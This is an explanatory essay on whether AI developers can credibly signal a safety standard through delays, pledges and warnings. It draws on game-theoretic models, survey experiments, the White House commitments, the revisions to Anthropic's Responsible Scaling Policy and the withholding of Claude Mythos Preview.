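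Quek tested all four kinds in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over territory, and that its signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. The table gives their average ratings.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
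|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Hand-tying | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when X could recover it. With the other three kinds of cost, the low-cost signal was slightly less credible than the free one, though these differences could be due to chance. If people respond to AI companies in the same way, a token delay may not make a developer any more credible. But Quek's participants judged threats rather than reassurances, and they were members of the public rather than executives at a competitor. The experiments also measured what people believe, which may differ from what they should believe.

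Most real signals combine several signalling mechanisms. When a company delays releasing an agent, the revenue it has already lost is a sunk cost, and the revenue it will lose next month is an instalment cost. If it has published conditions for release, it has also tied its hands. The safeguards it builds during the delay are partly a reducible cost, because they will save it trouble if it does launch carefully.

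### When the wrong type wants trust more

So far both types have valued a good reputation equally, except in the inspection example. Patell and Guest study a case where the type that others fear has more to gain from being trusted. In their case, the United States may gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning it could get its way in every area indefinitely. An aggressive US government would use this advantage to threaten other states' survival, and a restrained one would not. A rival state sees the government's signal and decides whether to start a preventive war before the United States gains the advantage.

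Suppose, for illustration, that war would cost the US government 10, and that exploiting the advantage would be worth 20 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government will pay up to 10 for a signal that prevents the war, while an aggressive one will pay up to 30 because it also gets to exploit its advantage. The aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so no amount can separate them. Instalments fail for the same reason, since both types pay them whatever they do later.

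A penalty for exploiting the advantage can still keep the peace. If the penalty is at least 20, even an aggressive government has no reason to exploit its advantage, so both types can accept the penalty and then behave well. The rival is safe without knowing which type it faces. Reducible costs can have the same effect, for example if a third party holds valuable American assets and returns them only if the government behaves well. These are pooling equilibria, which work by changing behaviour. The penalty would separate the types only if an aggressive government preferred immediate war to leaving its advantage unused. With these numbers, that government would have to lose at least 10 by leaving it unused, and the penalty would have to be at least 30.

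Even a large penalty may not deter a government once it has become far more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and other states might no longer be able to punish that country. One remedy they discuss is for the United States to keep AI chips somewhere it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them. They acknowledge that an aggressive government might be able to take such assets back by force.

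The type shift problem is that a government's aims may change after it sends a signal. Suppose the rival state would lose 40 if the United States exploited its advantage and 10 in a preventive war. After a reassuring signal, the rival will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a restrained government turning aggressive is no more than 10/40, or 25 per cent. This limit matters when the signal reassures the rival by revealing the government's intentions. A penalty that would deter even an aggressive government should still work after a change of type, unless the new leaders want dominance more than those who set the penalty allowed for.

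This model describes how a state would use overwhelming power and doesn't directly address how much risk a company accepts before releasing a product. A competitor that distrusts a developer usually won't start a war, and customers, courts and regulators can still punish the developer after a release. The model therefore doesn't rule out that sunk costs can reveal a safety standard, but it does show that a rival should compare both what each type of developer would gain from being trusted and what it would give up to send the signal.

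A lax developer may well gain more than a strict one from being thought strict. If a reputation for caution helps a company avoid regulation, it is worth little to a strict developer that would have met the rules anyway and a lot to a lax one that would have had to change its plans. In the earlier example, the strict developer loses 3 by delaying and the lax one loses 8. Suppose that having the rival certain of its strictness is worth 5 to the strict developer and 14 to the lax one. The strict developer will delay only if this raises the rival's belief that it is strict to at least 3/5, or 0.6. The lax developer will delay for anything above 8/14, or about 0.57. Any belief high enough to keep the strict developer delaying therefore leads every lax developer to delay too, which brings the belief back down to one half. The strict developer then stops delaying, and so does the lax one, because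 a delay no longer earns it any trust.

The power shift problem also has a commercial version. The threat of a fine or a lost contract may restrain a developer that expects to compete with the same companies for years, but not one that expects its next model to leave them far behind. A penalty that makes every developer behave well is enough for a rival that only wants its competitor's next release to be safe, but it is much less useful to a rival that wants to predict what the competitor will do once the penalty no longer applies.

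Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where the other side is unsure what the United States wants or can do, because reassurance then only needs to reduce fear below the level that would provoke an attack. A company's signal may likewise be useful without being conclusive. If a rival would slow down once it was 70 per cent confident that its competitor was strict, the 80 per cent confidence in the middle case above would be enough.

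### Claude and the GPT-4 system card

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 study from CSET, applied the four kinds of cost to AI. Besides military AI and governments' signals about democratic values, it examined two decisions by language model developers. OpenAI published a system card about GPT-4's risks when it launched the model in March 2023, and Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022.

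CSET regarded Anthropic's delay as the more successful signal. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes CSET's argument that waiting until another company had released a similar product showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause. CSET classed the revenue that Anthropic might lose as an instalment cost. It thought the system card did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety because the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

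A system card is easy to imitate, because a lax developer has to run many of the same tests to make a product it can sell, and it can publish the results. Imitation has probably become easier since 2023. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, points out that generative AI makes it much easier to produce the signals candidates use to show their quality, and it likely does the same for long safety reports. A card can still be informative if it contains admissions that a less scrupulous company would have left out, so a rival should pay more attention to what a card discloses than to whether one exists.

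Claude's delay is also weaker evidence than CSET's account suggests. A signal's cost is what the sender expected to lose when it made the decision, and before ChatGPT nobody knew how many people would want a chatbot. If Anthropic expected modest sales, a lax developer in its position might have waited too.

Anthropic ended the delay after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That release meant that launching Claude would no longer start a race and that staying out of the market would cost Anthropic more, but it did not make Claude any safer. CSET thought Anthropic's motive was to promote industry norms. The delay is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic did not want to go first, but much weaker evidence of how much risk it would accept from its own product.

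The comparison caused trouble at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who helped write the study, sat on the company's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reprimanded her by email, saying the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to a New York Times account summarised by Futurism. Columbia Journalism Review reports that he told her it was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic. The Decoder, citing the New Yorker, reports an allegation that Altman then misrepresented some directors' views to others in an attempt to remove her. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

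The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned less than five days later, and Toner left the board. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's statement that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* (Marcus) quotes her later remark that the press had "way overplayed" the paper. She said the problem was that after the paper came out, Altman began lying to other board members to push her off the board.

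The paper may not have caused the dismissal, but the reports suggest that OpenAI's chief executive cared a great deal about an unfavourable comparison in a policy study. By 2023, AI companies evidently valued a reputation for caution, so even a lax developer would have had reason to seek one.

Opinions of Anthropic have also changed. In March 2026 Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He called Anthropic perhaps the most striking example because it had always talked so much about safety. If Tegmark is right, Anthropic may have become less strict after 2023, which Patell and Guest would call a type shift. Alternatively, its standard may never have changed, and observers may have read too much into the delay.

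## Safety promises, cheap talk and the price of breaking one's word

A developer loses money when it delays a system, but it can promise for free never to deploy an unsafe one. Suppose a strict developer accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident and a lax one accepts 5 per cent, and both consider announcing "we will not deploy unless it is safe". Each wants its rival to believe this, because a reassured rival is less likely to cut corners to keep up. Both therefore make the announcement, so it doesn't help a rival tell a strict developer from a lax one. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it.

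A strict developer and a lax one can both sincerely call their systems safe, because each releases only systems that meet its own standard. The lax developer can say this even of an agent with a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident. Publishing a numerical limit on accident risk would remove this ambiguity, but a lax developer could publish a limit of 1 per cent as easily as a strict one unless outsiders could later compare that limit with its releases.

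### When free statements carry information

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how informative it can be. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, such as how severe a problem is, and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses a response that affects both of them. Both want a stronger response to a worse problem, but the sender always wants a somewhat stronger one than the receiver does.

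The receiver has no reason to trust precise reports, because the sender would exaggerate if they were taken at face value. Vague reports can still be truthful. If the sender says only which of a few broad ranges the problem falls into, it doesn't exaggerate, because naming the next range up would bring a stronger response than even the sender wants. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more ranges the sender can distinguish. If their interests are too far apart, the sender can convey nothing.

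Suppose two developers both fear an accident that would turn the public against AI agents. One discovers a flaw in a training method that both use. The flaw's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The competitor will match its precautions to the severity it expects, but the discoverer wants them 1 point higher, partly because precautions slow a competitor down. If each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the competitor's precautions and the level that side wants, the discoverer can credibly say "minor" for a severity below 3 and "serious" for anything above. The competitor then sets its precautions at 1.5 or 6.5, the averages of the two ranges. At a severity of exactly 3, the discoverer wants precautions of 4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of the line. If the discoverer wanted precautions at least 2.5 points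 higher than the competitor would choose, the competitor could not believe anything it said.

This warning is believable because the response the discoverer wants from its rival depends on whether the hazard is real. A developer's claim about its own safety standard is less believable, because strict and lax developers both want rivals to think they are strict. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore make developers roughly honest with each other about hazards without making their claims about their own caution more credible.

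A promise to wait can be uninformative even when both developers would rather wait together. Suppose each gets 10 if both hold back a risky kind of agent, 4 if both release it, 8 for releasing alone and 0 for waiting alone. A developer that expects its rival to wait will keep its own promise to wait, because 10 is better than 8. But a developer that distrusts its rival and plans to release will make the same promise, because it gets 8 instead of 4 if the rival waits. If releasing alone were worth only 3, perhaps because a lone releaser would take all the blame for an accident, a developer that planned to release would have no reason to promise falsely.

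In laboratory games, people often use nonbinding messages to build trust rather than to deceive, partly because they dislike lying and disappointing others. That dislike restrains a company less, because the executives who break a promise may not be the people who made it.

### How a public promise can become costly

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) explains how public statements can become more than cheap talk. It considers two governments in a crisis, each of which knows its own willingness to fight but not the other's. At any moment, either can attack, back down or escalate in public. A leader who escalates and then backs down suffers an *audience cost*, a penalty from the leader's own public. This penalty grows as the confrontation continues.

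A government unwilling to fight expects to back down eventually, so each further step is riskier for it than for a government ready for war. The unwilling government therefore tends to concede early or avoid the confrontation. The longer a government keeps escalating, the more likely it is to be one that would fight, so each side can revise its beliefs about the other. If the crisis lasts long enough, backing down becomes worse than war for both. Fearon concluded that a government whose public punishes retreat more severely can show its resolve with less escalation, and suggested that this gives democracies an advantage.

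A safety pledge can work similarly if a lax developer expects to want to break it. In the earlier example, where breaking the promise carried a penalty of 20, the expected penalty was 1 for the strict developer and 10 for the lax one, so only the strict developer would make the promise if a reputation for strictness was worth between 1 and 10. But an audience has to notice the breach and choose to punish it. If that happens only one time in four, the expected penalties drop to 0.25 and 2.5, and a lax developer will make the promise whenever the reputation is worth more than 2.5.

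When penalties are this weak, spending money may be a better signal than making a promise. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a state that wants to deter an attack but cannot create audience costs large enough to eliminate bluffing. The state does better by burning money if its adversary initially believes it is sufficiently likely to have little resolve. By analogy, if rivals think most developers are lax, a strict developer may do better to pay for visible precautions than to issue another pledge.

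### What experiments show

Tomz tested whether the public punishes empty threats in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He gave more than 1,000 American adults a story in which one country invades another. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to push the invaders back and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds either way, so any difference in approval comes from making a threat and not carrying it out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and the penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down.

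The penalty for backing down may be too small to change what leaders do. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the political damage from going to war. If war would hurt a leader more than backing down would, the threat remains hard to believe. For an AI company, the equivalent comparison is between the penalty for breaking a safety pledge and the profit from the release that breaks it.

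Snyder and Borghard made a broader objection in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), based on historical crises. They argued that leaders usually avoid threats explicit enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. They also doubted that foreign opponents understand these domestic pressures. Their first two points apply readily to AI companies, which can word their pledges loosely and whose customers may care more about the product than about whether the company keeps its pledges.

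Their doubt about foreign opponents has some historical support. Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba was one of Fearon's motivating examples, but Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, cite historical work suggesting that Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics. To test whether outsiders recognise the cost of backing down, they had 1,404 Americans read about a dispute between the United States and a fictional Country A over a military base. In some versions, Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then backed down, while in others the leader made no threat. The share of participants who thought Country A's people would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship,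 a difference that could be due to chance. Outsiders can therefore recognise that a foreign leader may lose approval at home by backing down, at least when a short text sets out the facts.

Safety pledges are closer to assurances than to threats, because they promise restraint. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup. Half were also told that the buildup went against the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

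Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. The rating of Japan, an American ally, fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People who admire an AI company may similarly forgive a broken pledge, while those who already distrust the company take it as confirmation of their doubts.

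Takei found weaker results for support for the policy change, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and in the country's citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant penalty, and none of those three measured willingness to work with the government. People believed a country's promises less after it broke one, but were still prepared to work with it. If customers behave the same way, a company that breaks a safety pledge may keep its sales but find its next pledge less useful.

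Evidence is mixed on whether voters punish their own leaders for breaking promises of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, but a 2023 replication by Takei and Paolino did not find this penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited.

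According to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. A developer with a large lead may have the same difficulty reassuring rivals, since they most want to be sure of the leader's restraint.

### Who could punish an AI company

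A developer answers to several audiences, and each sees only part of its conduct. The accountability test in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has three conditions. Others must be able to observe the conduct, make the developer justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification fails. The table applies the first and third conditions to a developer's main audiences.

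| Audience | What it can observe | How it can punish | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Internal tests and risk reports, depending on clearance | Resign, complain internally or speak out | Their pay and shares depend on the company's success |
| Customers | Products, published tests and news reports | Switch to a competitor | A broken pledge may bring them a better product sooner |
| Investors | Accounts and executives' disclosures | Withhold money or press the board | A pause reduces revenue |
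| Regulators | Incidents and documents that the law requires | Impose fines or restrictions | A voluntary pledge may go beyond the law |

Employees are the best informed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It also promised channels for anonymous complaints and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. The July 2026 version guarantees the full reports to at least 200 employees, rather than all cleared staff, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Other cleared staff get versions with minimal redactions. The change may be sensible for security, but it means fewer people can check the company's reasoning in full.

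California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic meets these requirements partly through a separate compliance document, so it can drop a promise from its voluntary policy without necessarily breaking any law.

### The White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 show how little outsiders may be able to see. The companies all signed the same eight commitments, which covered subjects such as adversarial testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published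 by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with the whole team.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent for this average, but the company scores it reports are consistent with 17 per cent. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

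A company can score zero without having broken its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it kept it. The company might protect its weights well and keep quiet about it for security reasons. The scores are therefore a better guide to what an audience could verify than to what companies did. Outsiders had no public evidence to distinguish a company that kept its word on weight security from one that ignored it, so they had little basis for punishing either.

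Signing revealed little, because the signatories went on to score anywhere from 13 to 83 per cent. The timing may have revealed more, since the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, although the White House may also have approached the most safety-conscious companies first. Even a perfect score would not show a company's safety standard, because none of the indicators measures how much risk the company would accept before a release.

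The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of compliance and require public reporting, for example six months after signing.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original pledge was more demanding, because keeping it could have meant stopping work on its main product. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", each with safeguards required for models of a given capability. The central promise, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

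By its second version, in October 2024, Anthropic's policy included an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

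Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both concerning models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A single close competitor with weak or unverifiable safeguards would release Anthropic from both promises. Its willingness to wait therefore depends on what it infers about rivals' safety, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to do so confidently.

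In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the July version, it went slightly further and stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy does not list. A lax developer could add the same sentence without giving anything up.

Anthropic feared that pausing alone would let the least careful companies set the pace, but it also gave practical reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said that defining those levels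 to be easy to meet would undermine the spirit of the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics objected more to the way Anthropic had benefited from its old policy than to the new one. thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future cooperation between companies and with governments harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had publicly rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger later said he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Habryka thinks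 the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for making the promise.

Defenders reply that the policy was always open to revision. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the warning in earlier versions that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop and that its new commitments to verifiable transparency still mattered to some degree.

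This dispute affects how much a rival should have learned from the pledge in 2023. If Anthropic's leaders always saw the policy as revisable, they may have expected changing it to do them little harm, and a lax developer with the same view could have made the same promise. In the earlier example, if breaking a promise lowers a developer's payoff by 20 but revising it in advance lowers it by only 4, the lax developer's expected loss falls from 10 to 2. If a reputation for strictness is worth more than 2, the lax developer would also make the promise, and rivals could no longer use it to tell strict developers from lax ones.

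### What the change cost

The most visible damage was to Anthropic's reputation. Almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from its core safety promises, according to thezvi, who now sees the company's commitments as statements of intent. Consumers' reaction is hard to isolate because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon around the same time brought it publicity and new users. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the new policy made any employee leave or any investor hesitate.

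The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), for which seven experts assessed nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger lines. Reviewers described this as moving the goalposts and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The index recommended that Anthropic reverse its change.

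Anthropic nevertheless kept the top position and its overall grade of C+ from the previous winter. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, and Google DeepMind also got a C. Only four of the 37 indicators behind the overall grade concern safety frameworks, so one withdrawn pledge could not have changed the grade much. But the result also shows a weakness of audience costs in a small industry. A customer or employee who wanted to punish Anthropic for retreating would have found that its main American competitors had retreated too.

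The panel was not inclined to be lenient. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions. Five of the nine companies completed the survey, so at least some of them care how audiences like this one see them.

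On this evidence, audience costs have been too small to make a promise to pause a reliable sign of a strict safety standard. Four leading companies made such promises and then weakened them as competition intensified, so a rival that relied on the promises would have misjudged all four. The promises did have some effect while they were not too hard to keep. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons misuse, and that it introduced the required safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Anthropic abandoned the pledge before reaching levels at which keeping it might have stopped development. A rival could reasonably have inferred from the 2023 policy that Anthropic would make moderate sacrifices for safety, but not that it would stop while others continued.

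OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's policy, as Anthropic had wanted. Once all the leading developers had such a document, a rival could no longer learn much from the fact that Anthropic had one.

A company that drops a promise may still do what it promised. As Rojas reported, Anthropic later postponed training its next major model from November 2026 to January 2027. In April, thezvi had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether this delay meets that test is debatable. But if no specific incident prompted the delay, as Anthropic's chief executive said, it is better evidence of the company's caution than the old pledge was.

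Rivals may also learn more from the new policy than from the old one. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can notice if one is missing. Each report must estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can still redact these reports and choose how to describe the danger. But a rival that reads several of them alongside the company's releases will have some evidence of the risks Anthropic knowingly accepted, which a promise to deploy only safe systems could not provide.

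## How withholding a dangerous model can advertise capability

When a company says it is holding back a model because the model is dangerous, a rival can conclude that the company is careful and that it has built something powerful. The rival might slow down because of the first conclusion or hurry because of the second. Anthropic gave its rivals grounds for both conclusions in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

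### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company withheld it largely because of its skill at cyberattack and defence, and it was the best-aligned model the company had trained.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's evidence that the model could, at a user's direction, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's previous best model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They withheld details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found because nobody had patched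 them yet. For some of these, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, so that outsiders could later check that Anthropic already had the finding in April.

Access went first to companies that could repair the flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Since Google develops competing models, at least one direct rival had access to Mythos Preview itself, though only for security work.

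Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected one. Still, the test was evidence of both danger and capability, and a company can hardly prove that its model is dangerous without also advertising how capable it is.

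On Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", a remark also reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concluded from public benchmarks that Mythos was a major advance in developing attacks. That supports Anthropic's description of the model but doesn't settle its motive, because an accurate warning can also be good marketing. Fable 5, the Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the public in June, cost twice as much as its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so the April warning also served as advance publicity for an expensive product.

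Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* contrasted two interpretations: the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model, or Anthropic was restricting the model over a specific threat of a kind the policy does not address. Either way, Anthropic went beyond its written rules. A voluntary decision is better evidence of caution than compliance with a rule, but a company may also withhold a model for the publicity.

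A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused fewer security requests, and the expansion of a vetted-access programme to thousands of individual defenders. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post on the announcement, called the model OpenAI's apparent "answer to Claude Mythos". But OpenAI had started the programme in February and said it was preparing for its own stronger models, so the timing does not prove that Anthropic's announcement caused the expansion. Wider access for defenders is also different from the faster research that a worried competitor would fear.

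### Ding's model of a warning

Anthropic published benchmark scores, so its rivals learned about the model's abilities directly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies the indirect case, in which a warning proves only that a hazard exists and the rival has to infer the sender's progress from the decision to warn.

A laboratory privately knows whether it is *advanced*, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up. It may also find verifiable evidence of a hazard, and advanced laboratories find it more often. A laboratory that finds such evidence also learns how much work a warning would take, such as arranging outside checks and removing details that would help attackers. It then warns or stays silent. Defenders respond to a warning by patching the flaw, while the rival decides whether to keep to its planned pace or accelerate its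 research.

The symbols below describe this choice, with the values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of laboratories with hazard evidence that are advanced | 0.6 |
| *u* | Belief that the sender is advanced at which the rival is just willing to accelerate | 0.5 |
| K_H | An advanced laboratory's loss if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| K_L | Any other laboratory's loss if the rival accelerates | 1 |
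| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning; all costs from 0 to *C* are equally likely | 10 |
| *b* | What a laboratory gains from warning, before these costs and losses | 1 or 2 |
| b† | Value of *b* from which the rival accelerates after every warning | 4 |

The threshold *u* depends on two opposing effects. Suppose accelerating is worth 10 to the rival if the other laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. Money and ordinary risk subtract 3 either way, and a confirmed hazard subtracts another 2 because rushing is now more dangerous. The rival then breaks even when it thinks there is a 5/10 chance that the other laboratory is advanced, compared with 3/10 without the hazard. The confirmed hazard by itself therefore discourages the rival, and only the implied progress can make it accelerate.

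### Why the rival accelerates only some of the time

When *b* = 1, if the rival never accelerated, laboratories would warn equally often whether or not they were advanced, and 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced ones. That is above the rival's threshold of 50 per cent, so it would want to accelerate after every warning.

If the rival accelerated after half of the warnings, an advanced laboratory would expect to lose 2 × 0.5 = 1 by warning, which equals what it would gain. No advanced laboratory would then warn, so the rival would have no reason to speed up to catch one.

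The two sides are in equilibrium when the rival accelerates after a quarter of warnings. An advanced laboratory then gains 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 from warning, before preparation costs. It warns only if its preparation cost is below 0.5, which happens 5 per cent of the time. Any other laboratory gains 0.75 and warns 7.5 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 laboratories with hazard evidence, 30 of the 600 advanced ones warn, as do 30 of the other 400. Half the warnings therefore come from advanced laboratories, so the rival has no reason to prefer either pace.

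Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose if the rival speeds up. A rival that understands this infers less progress from a warning (50 rather than 60 per cent here), even though it fully believes the evidence of danger. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) found a similar tendency in races without any safety hazard, where very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing their breakthroughs.

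Ding's general formula for the point at which acceleration becomes certain is

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

With the example's numbers, b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. If *b* is below b†, the rival accelerates after a fraction *b*/b† of warnings. The formula applies only if *q* is greater than *u*. Otherwise, even a randomly chosen laboratory with hazard evidence would be too unlikely to be advanced for the rival ever to accelerate.

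Suppose a government raises *b* to 2 by offering a reward for reporting hazards. The rival now accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories warn 10 per cent of the time and others 15 per cent. All three figures have doubled, but half the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so the rival's belief stays at 0.5. Among the same 1,000 laboratories, warnings rise from 60 to 120, and those followed by acceleration rise from 15 to 60. An official who checked only the accuracy and source of the warnings would miss this fourfold increase in racing.

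The belief stays constant because Ding assumes a single rival with a known threshold. If rivals have different costs of accelerating, a higher reward raises the belief, but the extra acceleration still limits the rise.

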